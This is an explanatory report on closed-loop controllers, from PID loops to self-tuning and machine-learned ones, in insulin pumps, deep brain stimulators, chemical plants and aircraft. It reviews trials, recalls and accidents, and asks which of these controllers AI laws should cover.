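# Whether AI laws should cover closed-loop controllers in medical and industrial devices

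## What is a closed-loop controller, and when does it learn?

A closed-loop controller is a device or program that repeatedly measures a quantity, compares it with a target and acts on the process to reduce the difference. Thermostats, cruise controls, automated insulin pumps and boiler controls all work this way. Most run on short formulas that engineers have used for generations. Some adjust their own settings while they run. A newer group is built with machine learning, which fits a program to data instead of having an engineer write its rules. Legislators who write laws for artificial intelligence (AI) have to decide which of these controllers, if any, to cover, and the choice depends on technical differences that a patient or plant operator usually cannot see.

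### The loop

The loop has four parts. A sensor takes a measurement. The controller, today usually software, uses the measurement and the target to produce a command. An actuator, such as a pump or a valve, carries out the command. The process being controlled responds, and the sensor measures the response, which closes the loop. Engineers call a lawn sprinkler on a timer open-loop because its schedule doesn't change when the ground is wet.

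In type 1 diabetes the body makes little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. An automated system does some of the work of dosing insulin. *Automated insulin delivery in older adults with type 1 diabetes* (Galeano, Mobilia and colleagues, 2026) describes how a sensor on the body tracks glucose continuously, an algorithm works out a dose and a pump delivers it, commonly every five minutes. The process being controlled is the wearer's own metabolism. *Closed-loop systems* (Kadiyala, Hovorka and Boughton, 2024) explains that commercial systems are still "hybrid", meaning that the wearer has to announce meals, because pumped insulin takes too long to pass from under the skin into the blood.

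Other hospital equipment uses the same layout. In *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, lists anaesthesia machines, ventilators, blood-pressure drug infusions and body-temperature systems alongside insulin delivery. The document's block diagram shows the patient as one of four blocks in the loop. The manufacturer designs the other three, but has to work with the patient's body as it is. How strongly a body responds to a drug differs between people, and in one person it changes with illness, other medicines and the time of day.

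In a boiler, the sensor may measure steam pressure, the actuator may be a fuel valve, and the process is the fire and the water above it. Large plants run many loops at once. *DeepThermal* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2021) reports 70 to 100 continuously adjustable variables in the combustion side of a coal-fired generating unit, with coal and air entering the burner at 20 to 48 points. Operators still control much of this by experience, on top of the automatic loops.

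### The standard formula

The most common controller by far is the proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller. Write e for the error, the target minus the measurement, and u for the command. Then

u(t) = Kp · e(t) + Ki · ∫ e(t) dt + Kd · de(t)/dt

The constants Kp, Ki and Kd, called gains, set the weight of each term. The proportional term reacts to the present error, so the fuel valve opens wider the further the boiler pressure lies below target. The integral term adds up past errors, so a small shortfall that persists produces a steadily stronger response. The derivative term uses the error's rate of change to extrapolate the error a short way into the future.

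The proportional, integral and derivative terms each compensate for a weakness in the others. In *Feedback Systems*, Åström and Murray (2020) simulate a simple process under proportional control alone. The output stops 50% short of the target with a gain of 1, 33% short with a gain of 2, and 17% short with a gain of 5. Raising the gain also makes the output swing more, and at a gain of 8 the loop becomes unstable. Adding the integral term removes the shortfall, provided the system settles. Too much integral gain brings the swings back. Derivative action can damp them, but it amplifies sensor noise.

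That drawback explains why many plants leave the derivative term out. Åström and Murray cite a survey of more than 100 boiler-turbine units in Guangdong, China, in which 94.4% of controllers used only the proportional and integral terms, 3.7% used all three and 1.9% used something more advanced. A wider survey of over eleven thousand controllers in refining, chemicals and paper found that 97% belonged to the PID family. A law that covered all "automatic control" would therefore apply overwhelmingly to PID controllers.

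PID control is also used in medical devices. Medtronic's MiniMed 780G insulin system runs on a PID algorithm, according to Galeano and colleagues. The review *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery* describes PID as transparent and robust, but notes that it responds only after glucose has changed, which is late when a meal raises glucose quickly.

### Six kinds of controller

Engineers have devised many alternatives to a PID loop with constant gains. For the legal question, six kinds are enough.

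| Kind | What the maker decides before sale | What changes in use | What determines the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | The formula, and usually the settings | Only the commands | A person, who may retune the settings |
| Gain-scheduled | Several sets of settings and a rule for switching | Which set is active | A measured operating condition |
| Model predictive | A model of the process, a time horizon, a goal and limits | The plan of action, at every step | An optimisation using the model |
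| Self-tuning | The form of the model, an estimation method and a design formula | The estimates, and with them the settings | Data from the running process, through the formula |
| Frozen learned | Training data, a training goal and the finished program | Only the commands | The maker, who may issue a new version |
| Online-learning | A starting program and a learning rule | The learned program itself | Data from use, through the learning rule |

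A fixed controller still needs somebody to choose its settings. In industry an engineer often does this on site, and since the early 1980s many commercial PID controllers have had a button that does it automatically. In one common method, pressing the button makes the controller switch the actuator back and forth between two levels, so that the process swings gently. The controller computes new gains from the height and period of the swing, then holds them constant until someone presses the button again. Åström and Hägglund (2006), in *Automatic Tuning and Adaptation*, call this tuning on demand.

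A gain-scheduled controller stores a table of gains. For a boiler, one row might hold the gains for low load and another those for full load, and the controller selects the row using the measured load. The technique began in flight control, because an aircraft handles differently at different speeds and heights. Åström and Hägglund prefer it to continuous self-adjustment wherever a measurement can predict how the process will change, because it is simpler, follows rapid changes and gives more robust performance. It fails where no such measurement exists, and they give wear, fouling and unmeasured variation in raw materials as examples. The advantage for a regulator is that every setting the device will ever use is written down before the device is switched on.

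Model predictive control acts on a forecast instead of reacting to an error. At each step, the controller uses a model to predict the results of different sequences of actions and picks the sequence that keeps the prediction closest to the target within the allowed limits. It carries out only the first action, then repeats the process with the next measurement. Insulin systems most commonly look 30 to 60 minutes ahead. According to *From algorithm to alarm*, their model may be a detailed account of how the body regulates glucose, or a simpler "black box" fitted to glucose and insulin records by pattern recognition. Machine learning can therefore supply the model while the optimisation around it stays classical.

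The label "model predictive" also doesn't indicate whether the model changes in use. Kadiyala and colleagues compare six commercial insulin systems and mark five of them as adapting to the wearer. The exception, Tandem's Control-IQ, uses model predictive control with background rates and correction factors that someone has programmed. CamAPS FX, also model predictive, keeps recalculating the wearer's insulin sensitivity and how long insulin stays active. Omnipod 5 calculates a new background rate from the average total daily dose each time the pump is replaced. Controllers that change their own settings without a neural network are thus an everyday product for people with diabetes.

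The self-tuning controller is the classical form of that idea. In *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021) date the engineering definition to 1957, when Drenick and Shahbender described a system that monitors its own performance and adjusts its parameters to improve it. Early work aimed at autopilots for aircraft whose flying conditions varied too widely for constant gains. The self-tuning version has two stages. An estimator compares the process's behavior with the model's prediction and corrects the model's parameters. A design formula then calculates the gains from those parameters, as an engineer would. Annaswamy and Fradkov use "learning" for the first stage, to mean exactly that the estimates converge to the true values.

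A frozen learned controller finishes learning before the device is put into use. Zhan and colleagues built their combustion system from the stored operating records of power stations, without letting the program experiment on a live boiler. They first trained a neural network (a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights) to imitate the combustion process. They then used the real records and the more reliable simulated data to train a policy, which maps sensor readings to valve and baffle positions. The training objective counted combustion efficiency at 0.8 and cuts in nitrogen oxides at 0.2, with penalties for breaching limits on load, pressure and temperature. Four large coal-fired plants in China adopted the system. Such a policy is a closed-loop controller if its output goes straight to the valves, but not if an operator first decides whether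 to follow it, because a person then closes the loop.

Medical researchers have also tested trained networks in place of conventional control algorithms. At the University of Virginia, researchers used one as the dosing algorithm of an artificial pancreas in 15 adults. It kept them in the target glucose range for almost the same time as the team's existing advanced algorithm, with far less computing, according to UVA School of Medicine's *Adding AI to Artificial Pancreas Enhances Efficiency, Study Finds*. Pryor and colleagues later replaced a model predictive algorithm with a network that needs just 11 kilobytes of storage. The systematic review *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* reports that 99% of the network's small automatic doses came within 0.0317 units of the original algorithm's doses, and that the two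 never differed when glucose was below 70 mg/dL (milligrams per decilitre), the usual threshold for low blood sugar. The comparison used past data, and the trial of the 11-kilobyte network had six participants, so the results are weak evidence of how the network behaves on glucose patterns unlike those in its training.

Unlike a frozen controller, an online-learning controller keeps learning while it runs. In UVA Health's posting of the same announcement, Boris Kovatchev, who directs the Virginia centre, presented the neural-network version as a way for the algorithm to learn from its wearer's data, which could lead to "real-time, AI-driven personalized insulin delivery". *Intelligent Control with Artificial Neural Networks for Automated Insulin Delivery Systems* (de Farias and Bessa, 2022) proposes a fully online-learning design, in which a small neural network inside the control law adapts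 as it runs, with no model of the patient and no meal announcements. *AI for Closed-Loop Control Systems* (Schöning, Riechmann and Pfisterer, 2022) advises against letting a neural network retune a controller during operation where the process is safety-critical, on the grounds that nobody can simulate or test the full range of behaviour that could result.

### Two separate properties

Being made by machine learning and changing in use are separate properties, and a controller can have one, both or neither. A frozen learned controller was made by machine learning but doesn't change in use, so it responds to a given history of readings on its thousandth day exactly as it did on its first. A self-tuning controller is written entirely by engineers, but its response to the same readings may be different next week. Online-learning controllers have both properties. Fixed and gain-scheduled controllers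 have neither, and nor does a model predictive controller whose model is hand-built and constant. The term "adaptive controller" covers any controller that changes its own settings in use, which includes self-tuning and online-learning controllers but not frozen learned ones.

Everyday talk of "AI that learns" confuses training before use with adjustment during use. Training produced the 11-kilobyte network but not the algorithm it replaced, though the two give nearly the same doses. CamAPS FX and Control-IQ are both model predictive, but only CamAPS FX adjusts to its wearer.

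Neither property has a sharp boundary. Schöning and colleagues point out that a neural network can choose the gains of an ordinary PID controller before use, and engineers can then check those numbers like any others. People may disagree about whether machine learning "made" that controller, but the plant runs only the three-term formula. Real devices also combine trained and untrained parts. Mosquera-Lopez, Wilson and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling fully automated insulin delivery through meal detection and size estimation*, joined a model predictive controller to a neural network that detects meals and doses for them. The network detected 83.3% of meals, on average 25.9 minutes after they began, and 16.6% of its detections were false. Although the trained component is an add-on, a false detection can trigger a meal-sized dose of insulin when the patient hasn't eaten.

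The border between self-tuning and online learning is the hardest to draw. Annaswamy and Fradkov show that the adaptive controllers of the 1950s and the pattern-recognition machines of the early 1960s used the same kind of update, which nudges each parameter in the direction that reduces the error. Sutton and colleagues titled a 1992 paper *Reinforcement learning is direct adaptive optimal control*. In practice, the two kinds differ mostly in what their parameters stand for. A self-tuning controller typically adjusts a few numbers with a physical meaning, such as how far one unit of insulin lowers glucose. An engineer can say in advance which values of these numbers would be absurd, but can seldom do so for the weights of a neural network.

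### A worked example

A small calculation shows why anyone would want a controller that changes in use, and what can go wrong with it. Take an insulin pump that delivers a steady background rate, on which the wearer's glucose stays at 180 mg/dL. Let y be how far extra insulin has lowered glucose below that level, and let u be the extra insulin in each five-minute step, in arbitrary units. A negative u means that the pump gives less than the background rate. In each step a tenth of the lowering wears off, and every unit of extra insulin adds b:

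y(next) = 0.9y + bu

The controller is purely proportional, with gain K:

u = K(target − y)

Putting the second equation into the first gives

y(next) = (0.9 − bK)y + bK · target

Each step multiplies the distance between y and its resting point by 0.9 − bK. If that number is between −1 and 1, the distance shrinks and the loop is stable. Outside that range, the distance grows. A negative number makes y jump from one side of the resting point to the other at each step.

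Suppose b = 0.1, K = 5 and the target is to lower glucose by 60, to 120. The multiplier is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, so each step removes 60% of the remaining distance to the level where glucose settles. Glucose quickly settles at 130, which is 10 above the target. This gap is typical of proportional control, and an integral term would remove it.

If the wearer becomes four times as sensitive to insulin, b rises to 0.4. With K still at 5, the multiplier is 0.9 − 2 = −1.1, and the loop diverges. From 50, y goes to 65, then 48.5, then 66.7, then 46.7, each swing a tenth larger than the one before. If the pump stays within its limits, glucose is down to 70 after 21 steps, or an hour and three quarters, and the swings are still growing. In a real device they would stop growing once the pump had shut off or reached its maximum rate. The loop diverges because the patient has changed, even though the device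 hasn't broken and still uses the formula that worked well before.

A cautious designer could have chosen K = 1.25 from the start, since that gain is stable for both values of b. But on an ordinary day, when b = 0.1, the multiplier is 0.775, so the response is slow and glucose settles at about 147 instead of 130. A fixed gain has to be low enough to remain stable in the wearer's most sensitive state, which makes control worse in every other state.

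A self-tuning controller avoids the compromise by estimating b and setting K to 0.5 divided by the estimate. Without noise, one step is enough to calculate b. In the first step after the change, y went from 50 to 65 with u = 50, so b = (65 − 0.9 × 50)/50 = 0.4. The controller resets K to 1.25, which returns the multiplier to 0.4, and the loop behaves as it did originally.

The adaptive controller depends on an accurate estimate. Suppose the wearer eats something during that same step that raises glucose by 15. Then y stays at 50, the estimate is (50 − 45)/50 = 0.1, and the estimator detects no change. K remains at 5 and the loop diverges just as the fixed one did. A wrong estimate can also do harm where a fixed controller would have done none. If the wearer's sensitivity is still 0.1 and a snack raises glucose by only 3.75 in one step, the estimate falls to 0.025, K jumps to 20, and the multiplier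 becomes 0.9 − 2 = −1.1. The loop then diverges even though the patient has not changed.

Overestimating the sensitivity does less harm. An estimate twice the true value halves K, which leaves the loop stable but slow and further from its target. In this model, the loop stays stable as long as the true sensitivity is less than 3.8 times the estimate. Real bodies respond with delays that the model leaves out, and delay generally makes a loop less stable.

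Practical estimators average over many steps, so one snack would not distort their estimates so badly. But self-tuning controllers have a long-known weakness, which is that they treat their estimates as true. Control engineers call this certainty equivalence. Annaswamy and Fradkov stress that estimates converge only when the signals in the loop vary enough to identify the process, a condition known as persistent excitation. When a loop is holding steady, as intended, the controller may learn little from it. In 1960 the Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum described the dilemma that a controller has to probe the process to learn about it but be careful to control it, and more of one means less of the other. For an insulin pump, probing would mean varying a patient's insulin to see what happened, which few patients would welcome.

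The model can also have the wrong form, so that no estimate could be right. Åström and Hägglund describe a loop that oscillates because a valve sticks. Nearly all automatic tuners respond by lowering the gain, which only slows the oscillation. The remedy is to repair the valve. Designers of adaptive controllers limit how far the settings can move and try to prove that the process, controller and estimator stay stable together, but those proofs also rest on assumptions about the process.

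### Two kinds of law

Closed-loop controllers can fall under both product safety law and AI law. Product safety law is concerned with what a device can do to people. The FDA, for example, sets a medical device's route to market according to its risk and how much control is needed to make it reasonably safe and effective. Its guidance on closed-loop devices covers algorithms based on mathematical models, clinical decision tables and machine learning in the same document. Whether AI law applies depends first on how the controller was built. The European Union's AI Act covers a controller only if it meets the Act's definition of an "AI system", and the danger it poses matters only after that. If a pump overdoses its wearer because of a bad estimate of b, the pump is equally a concern for product safety law whether the estimate came from algebra or a neural network, but that difference may determine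 whether an AI law applies.

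## What have automatic controllers achieved, and how have they failed?

Automated insulin delivery has stronger evidence than most uses of closed-loop control, because researchers have compared it with ordinary treatment in randomised trials. The trials mainly report time in range, which is the share of the day that glucose spends between 70 and 180 mg/dL, and HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over the previous two to three months. Lower HbA1c means less long-term damage to eyes, kidneys and nerves.

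### Trials of automated insulin delivery

The main trial of Tandem's Control-IQ, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2019, followed 168 people aged 14 or over for six months. Two thirds used Control-IQ, and the rest used a pump and a glucose sensor without the automated system. *New closed-loop insulin systems* reports that time in range rose from 61% to 71% with Control-IQ and stayed at 59% in the comparison group. Nobody in either group had severe hypoglycaemia, meaning low glucose that requires another person's help. One Control-IQ user had diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood caused by too little insulin. Control-IQ is a model predictive controller that works from programmed settings, so these gains did not depend on adaptation.

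Later studies found similar benefits. *Daytime and nighttime glycemic control with control-IQ technology vs. standard therapy* pools seven randomised trials and finds that Control-IQ added 11.75 percentage points of time in range, or about 2.8 hours a day, and lowered HbA1c by 0.38 points, with no significant change in daytime lows. *Improvement in Glucometric Outcomes After Control-IQ Initiation* reports on a 13-week trial of 102 children aged two to six, in which time in range rose from 56.7% to 69.3% with Control-IQ and barely changed with standard care. Two severe lows and one case of ketoacidosis occurred among the 68 children on Control-IQ, against one severe low among the other 34. *Comparison Between Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery System (the Artificial Pancreas) and Sensor-Augmented Pump* reports on a crossover trial of a different model predictive system, in which 36 adults spent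 12 days on each treatment. Automation raised their time in range from 61% to 69% and cut time below 70 mg/dL from 3.5% to 1.6%.

The iLet bionic pancreas is an adaptive controller that sets its initial dosing from the wearer's body weight and then adjusts it. The wearer announces meals only roughly, without counting carbohydrates. Its 13-week trial, also in the *New England Journal of Medicine* (2022), had 440 participants in three groups: one on usual care with a glucose sensor, one on the iLet with standard rapid insulin, and one of adults on the iLet with a faster insulin. In the main comparison, HbA1c fell from 7.9% to 7.3% with the iLet and stayed at 7.7% with usual care. Among adults using the iLet with standard insulin, 43% lowered their HbA1c by at least half a percentage point, compared with 17% in usual care, according to *Review wetenschappelijk congres American Diabetes Association*,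 a Dutch conference report. The rate of severe hypoglycaemia was 17.7 events per 100 person-years with the iLet and 10.8 with usual care, or roughly ten events among 219 people and three among 107. Chance could easily produce that difference. Nobody in either group had ketoacidosis.

A 2025 meta-analysis, *Efficacy and Safety of iLet Bionic Pancreas*, reports that HbA1c fell by 0.5 to 0.6 points across four studies. All four lasted 13 weeks and covered the same ages as the 2022 trial, so they are probably separate reports on that trial and its extension and add little independent evidence.

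Both the iLet and Control-IQ increased time in range by about 11 percentage points in their main trials. This is weak evidence that adaptation makes no difference, because no trial randomised people between the two systems. The comparison was harder in the iLet trial because 31% of its participants were already using a hybrid closed loop when they joined. The iLet also requires less work from its wearer, a benefit that glucose figures don't measure.

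Trials of this size reveal little about rare failures. In the 2019 trial, 112 people used Control-IQ for half a year, or 56 person-years, without a severe low. When no events occur in n person-years, the upper 95% confidence limit on the true rate is about 3/n, here around five per 100 person-years. *One Year Real-World Use of the Control-IQ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop Technology* follows more than 9,000 users in ordinary use for twelve months. It finds that time in the target glucose range rose by over ten percentage points and stayed higher all year, while readings below 70 mg/dL held steady at about 1%. But the study has no comparison group, and it includes only people who had enough sensor data before and after they started.

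### A brain stimulator called "adaptive"

Deep brain stimulation treats Parkinson's disease with electrical pulses from electrodes implanted in the brain. Conventional stimulators keep the strength of the pulses constant. Medtronic's adaptive version measures a rhythm in the patient's brain activity that changes with symptoms, and raises or lowers the strength in response. Medtronic's *BrainSense™ and Adaptive DBS (aDBS)* explains that clinicians set the signal thresholds and the minimum and maximum strength. Only the pulse strength changes between visits, so the controller itself is fixed, although it is called adaptive.

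*Long-Term Personalized Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson Disease* (Bronte-Stewart, Beudel, Ostrem and colleagues, 2025) reports the main trial, ADAPT-PD. It enrolled 68 people who were already stable on continuous stimulation. Forty-five reached the main evaluation and spent 30 days in one or both of two modes. The dual-threshold mode adjusts stimulation over minutes, and the single-threshold mode adjusts it within milliseconds. The trial would succeed if at least half the participants kept most of their "on" time, the hours when symptoms are under control without troublesome involuntary movements. The researchers decided after the fact to allow a loss of up to two hours a day. By that standard, 91% of participants kept enough "on" time in dual-threshold mode and 79% did in single-threshold mode.

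Medtronic reports that Parkinson's patients gained an average of 1.3 hours of good "on" time a day with adaptive stimulation in dual-threshold mode, compared with continuous stimulation. However, patients recorded this time in their own diaries and knew that they had switched to adaptive stimulation. Medtronic acknowledges that this design cannot show that adaptive stimulation is superior. During set-up, about a quarter of patients had involuntary movements and nearly as many had worse Parkinson's symptoms. Reprogramming resolved all but one of the stimulation-related problems, and no serious device-related adverse events occurred through about ten further months of follow-up.

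The dropouts matter more for judging who would benefit. Medtronic says it lost 23 participants before the evaluation largely because of screening criteria and personal reasons. A 2026 review, *Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease*, attributes the exclusions to intolerance or a poor brain signal, and notes that only 44% of those enrolled tolerated both modes. On either account, the favourable percentages describe people whose brain signals suited the device. A later study of eight patients, *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease*, lists wrong adjustments caused by signal artefacts as one difficulty in programming the device.

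### A learned controller in a chemical plant

The best-documented learned controller in industry runs a distillation column at a plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, formerly owned by JSR and now by ENEOS Materials. The column purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. Its conventional controls could not keep the liquid level steady while making full use of waste heat, so operators adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes.

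Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of control systems, built a replacement for the operators using reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives scores for the results and learns which actions score well. Yokogawa (2022) describes training the controller on a simulator of the plant and checking it against past and live data. Operators then spent six months reviewing its recommendations and entering the ones they accepted, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*. From 17 January to 21 February 2022, the controller operated the valves directly and continuously for 35 days. The operators never took over, and no batch fell outside specification. During the run, some operators phoned a manager to ask whether they could switch the controller off, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of.

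ENEOS Materials formally adopted the controller after about a year. Yokogawa (2023) reports that it used 40% less steam than manual control while outdoor temperatures varied by about 40°C. Control Global reported in 2026 that it had run for more than four years without problems related to the model. Yoshiro Sakura of ENEOS told a Yokogawa conference that "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". ENEOS kept the plant's alarms and interlocks, which block dangerous operations whatever the controller commands, and added rule-based limits on the controller.

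The published accounts describe a learned controller that did not keep learning while in use. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* reports that engineers installed a more stable version in April 2022, after a maintenance shutdown, and were later building another. If the new version performed poorly, staff could go back to the old one.

All of this evidence comes from the supplier and its customer, and Yokogawa sponsored the Control Global coverage. The 40% saving was measured against people turning valves, because the team chose a task that conventional control had failed to automate. It doesn't show that a learned controller beats a well-tuned conventional one.

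A larger installation followed in 2025 at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where several learned controllers work together to remove acid gases. Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone* says these controllers also moved from a simulator to the live plant, with the existing safety functions still in place. Cook (2025) reports that the plant used 10–15% less steam and amine (the liquid that absorbs the gases) and about 5% less electricity. Trained controllers are now in industrial service at these plants and at the Chinese power stations that adopted DeepThermal. None of the accounts describes a controller that keeps learning while it runs the live plant.

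### When the sensor is wrong

On 24 November 2025 Abbott told customers to stop using certain FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus glucose sensors, which could read lower than the wearer's true glucose. By 7 January 2026 the company had reported 860 serious injuries and seven deaths associated with the fault, according to the FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall*. Becker's Hospital Review reported in *FDA flags Abbott glucose sensors after deaths, injuries* that about three million of the sensors had gone to the US, but that all seven deaths occurred elsewhere.

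A person who sees a falsely low glucose reading may eat sugar or skip an insulin dose. An automated pump responds to such a reading by cutting insulin itself, even while its wearer sleeps. CamAPS FX, an adaptive system, sets delivery every 8 to 12 minutes based on the sensor's readings and their trend, according to *Sensor*, a question sheet for its users. Abbott also lists the iLet, Omnipod 5 and Tandem's t:slim X2 as partners for the Libre 3 Plus, so the same sensor provides readings to both adaptive and non-adaptive systems.

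A warning about a faulty sensor can overlook the controller that relies on it, as happened in New Zealand. Medsafe, the country's device regulator, issued *Recall of FreeStyle Libre 3 Plus CGM sensors (some batches only)* (2025) four days after Abbott's letter. The notice warned that people might skip insulin doses or eat too much, but it did not mention pumps. It also told health professionals that they need not contact patients, who would have had a message in the app. Health authorities later began a national incident response after reports of severe harm, including intensive-care admissions with ketoacidosis. Pinnacle Health's *Freestyle Libre 3 Plus sensor manufacturing issue* explains that a Ypso pump running CamAPS can reduce insulin in response to falsely low readings, and that glucose can then climb very high while the display still looks low. Telephone health services set out to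 reach about 1,800 sensor users because some had not received or understood the earlier notices.

The simplified pump that had a target of 120 mg/dL and settled at 130 illustrates the mechanism. If its sensor reads 40 mg/dL too low from the start, the fixed version lets true glucose settle at about 163 while the display shows 123. The self-tuning version does slightly worse, leaving true glucose at 170 while the display shows 130, because it treats the low readings as a sign of unusual sensitivity to insulin and lowers its gain from 5 to 1. Neither version has a second measurement that would reveal the error.

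The deadliest failure of this type involved a fixed, hand-written rule that worked as its designers specified. On the Boeing 737 MAX, a program called MCAS moved the tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. On Lion Air Flight 610, in October 2018, the sensor was wrong by about 21 degrees. Indonesia's accident investigators found that MCAS relied on that one sensor, although the aircraft carried two, and that it pushed the nose down again after the pilots corrected it. The crash killed 189 people. A false reading triggered the same program on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, and 157 people died. Boeing rewrote the rule so that it compares both sensors and acts only once each time the angle rises.

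At the Buncefield fuel depot, north of London, control-room staff were part of the control loop. On 11 December 2005 the gauge on a petrol tank stuck, so they saw a constant level while a pipeline kept filling the tank. An independent switch should have stopped the flow when the tank was full, but it didn't work because nobody had fitted the padlock that held its test lever in the working position. Petrol overflowed, and the vapour exploded and injured 43 people. Investigators found that the gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August. The accident happened because the depot had one unreliable measurement and a backup that didn't work, not because of any algorithm, fixed or learned. Those two faults are hazards for any controller.

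### Recalls of automated pumps

The FDA has classified recalls of several automated insulin systems as Class I, its most serious category, which it uses when a product has a reasonable probability of causing serious harm or death. Most of these recalls were for faults outside the dosing algorithm.

Tandem's Mobi pump has been recalled twice because its software detected faults that did not exist. In one recall, described in the FDA's *Insulin Pump Correction*, the pump could report a false motor failure and stop delivering insulin. MedTech Dive reported that more than 17,700 devices were affected. In the other, the pump could falsely detect a blockage and suspend insulin until the wearer responded, as Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026) reported in November. In 2024, a version of Tandem's phone app caused a recall because it repeatedly crashed and restarted, draining the pump's battery. The FDA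 recorded the cause as a software design change, and Cardiovascular Business' *FDA announces Class I recall after insulin pump software causes 224 injuries* counts 85,863 devices in the recall.

Insulet's Omnipod 5, which adapts its background insulin rate, had two recalls for leaks in 2026. The FDA's April *Insulin Pump Recall* concerned torn tubing inside the pump. The FDA's July *Insulin Pump Recall* concerned tears in the small tube that enters the skin, and also covered two manually controlled Omnipod models.

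| Device | Fault | Serious injuries reported | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tandem Mobi | False blockage alarms | 1,248 by 28 October 2026 | Newsroom America |
| Omnipod 5 | Torn internal tubing | 476 by 17 April 2026 | FDA |
| Tandem t:slim X2 phone app | Crashes that drained the battery | 224 (all injuries) by 15 April 2024 | Cardiovascular Business |
| Omnipod 5, DASH and Eros | Torn tube at the skin | 24 by 20 May 2026 | FDA |
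| Tandem Mobi | False motor failure | 4 by 4 November | MedTech Dive |

The companies reported no deaths in the false-blockage recall or either Omnipod recall.

If a leak keeps glucose from falling, the automated pump Omnipod 5 can raise delivery until it reaches a limit and alerts the wearer. A manual pump lacks this chance of detecting the leak. However, the FDA warned that leaks may trigger no alert. The software also adapts from one pump to the next, so if it counts leaked insulin as delivered, it could set the next pump's background rate too high. The FDA's notices mention only the risk of too little insulin.

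Ordinary programming errors in dosing software led to two recalls of Control-IQ+, an update of the non-adaptive Control-IQ. One version miscalculated the glucose trend across a gap in sensor data if the reading before or after the gap was above 255 mg/dL. It could then give too much or too little insulin, according to ItsRecalled, a website that republishes FDA data. The other error could cause an unexpected automatic correction dose in pumps paired with Dexcom's G7 sensor, according to AI Analytics' *FDA recall Z-0232-2026*. The FDA record of a separate recall of 85 units includes instructions for users to turn Control-IQ+ off and continue with the pump's programmed doses.

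### The X-15

The clearest case of adaptation contributing to a death occurred in 1967 and involved the X-15, an American rocket aircraft. The X-15 flew from dense air to the edge of space, and no single controller gain suited both. On the third X-15, an adaptive controller called the MH-96 raised its own gains until it detected a small oscillation, then lowered them slightly. Engineers had written its rules by hand.

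On 15 November 1967 an electrical disturbance degraded the aircraft's controls during the climb. The pilot, Michael Adams, let the aircraft drift off its heading, and it entered a spin at about five times the speed of sound. The aircraft came out of the spin into a steep dive. The MH-96 then entered a sustained oscillation that kept its gains high as the air thickened, when they should have fallen. The pitching grew until the aircraft broke up, and Adams died. NASA's accident board attributed the loss of control to distraction, a misread instrument and possibly vertigo, with the electrical disturbance adding to Adams's workload. The controller's adaptation may have prevented Adams from recovering, though it did not start the accident.

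### Does danger follow learning?

None of these accidents or recalls involved a controller known to have been trained by machine learning, but this is weak reassurance because so few such controllers are in service. By the same 3/n rule, four accident-free years at one distillation column rule out, with 95% confidence, only accident rates above about three in four years. But designers of hazardous plants often aim for less than one serious accident in thousands of years. Online-learning controllers have hardly any operating record.

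The injury totals don't show which kind of controller is safer either. Nobody has published them per hour of use, and a widely used product will collect more reports than a rare one. The companies count injuries "associated with" a fault, which may include injuries the fault didn't cause. Regulators' notices describe the defect and the affected batches but seldom name the control algorithm, so a reader has to learn from other sources that Omnipod 5's algorithm is adaptive.

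Some faults are probably also more likely to be reported than others. A torn tube is visible in a returned pump, and the manufacturer can use the batch number to find other pumps that may be affected. A self-tuning pump that has wrongly estimated its wearer's sensitivity to insulin is still working as designed, and the resulting low glucose looks like an ordinary part of having diabetes, so the patient may never report it. Harm from adaptation could therefore be more common than the recalls suggest, though none of the evidence here shows that it is.

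A fixed, hand-written rule can be predictable and still be unsafe. MCAS was predictable, and it contributed to 346 deaths. It could repeatedly move the stabilizer on the aircraft's tail based on readings from one sensor. The learned controller at Yokkaichi moves only two valves within set limits, cannot override the interlocks, and can be switched off by operators. These cases differ too much to isolate the effect of learning, but they suggest that a controller's power over the process and the checks around it matter at least as much as whether engineers trained it or wrote its rules by hand.

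A better comparison is feasible for insulin pumps. The one-year study of Control-IQ used nearly a billion data points from Tandem's database. If manufacturers matched such records to injury reports, and included the software version and settings in use at the time, regulators could directly compare the rates of severe low blood sugar in adaptive and non-adaptive systems.

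## How can a controller that changes in use be shown to be safe?

Testers examine a controller before sale with the settings it has at the time. A fixed controller keeps those settings, so any new danger has to come from the process, the sensor or the actuator. An adaptive controller's settings change with the data it receives in use, and testers can't try every possible sequence of data in a laboratory.

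In a fixed loop with linear parts, a disturbance can change the output but cannot make the loop unstable, so an engineer can check stability once. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985) point out in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* that this is no longer true once the controller adapts, because stability then depends on the commands and disturbances that the loop meets. A successful test of an adaptive loop therefore shows only that it was stable under the commands and disturbances in that test.

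### How adaptation goes wrong

While a loop is steady and its data uninformative, the controller's estimates can drift without any visible effect. If they drift far enough, the loop becomes unstable and its output oscillates. The oscillation provides informative data, so the estimates recover and the loop becomes steady again, perhaps for a long time. Engineers call this bursting. Tsakalis (1997), in *Bursting Scenaria in Adaptive Algorithms*, showed that it can affect a wide class of estimators and derived a lower bound on how badly they perform in the worst case. A short test could easily fall within a steady period and miss the instability.

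The controller also shapes the data from which it learns. In the simplified insulin pump used earlier, with gain K = 5, sensitivity b = 0.1 and a target of lowering glucose by 60, the lowering y follows

y(next) = 0.9y + 0.1 × 5(60 − y) = 0.4y + 30

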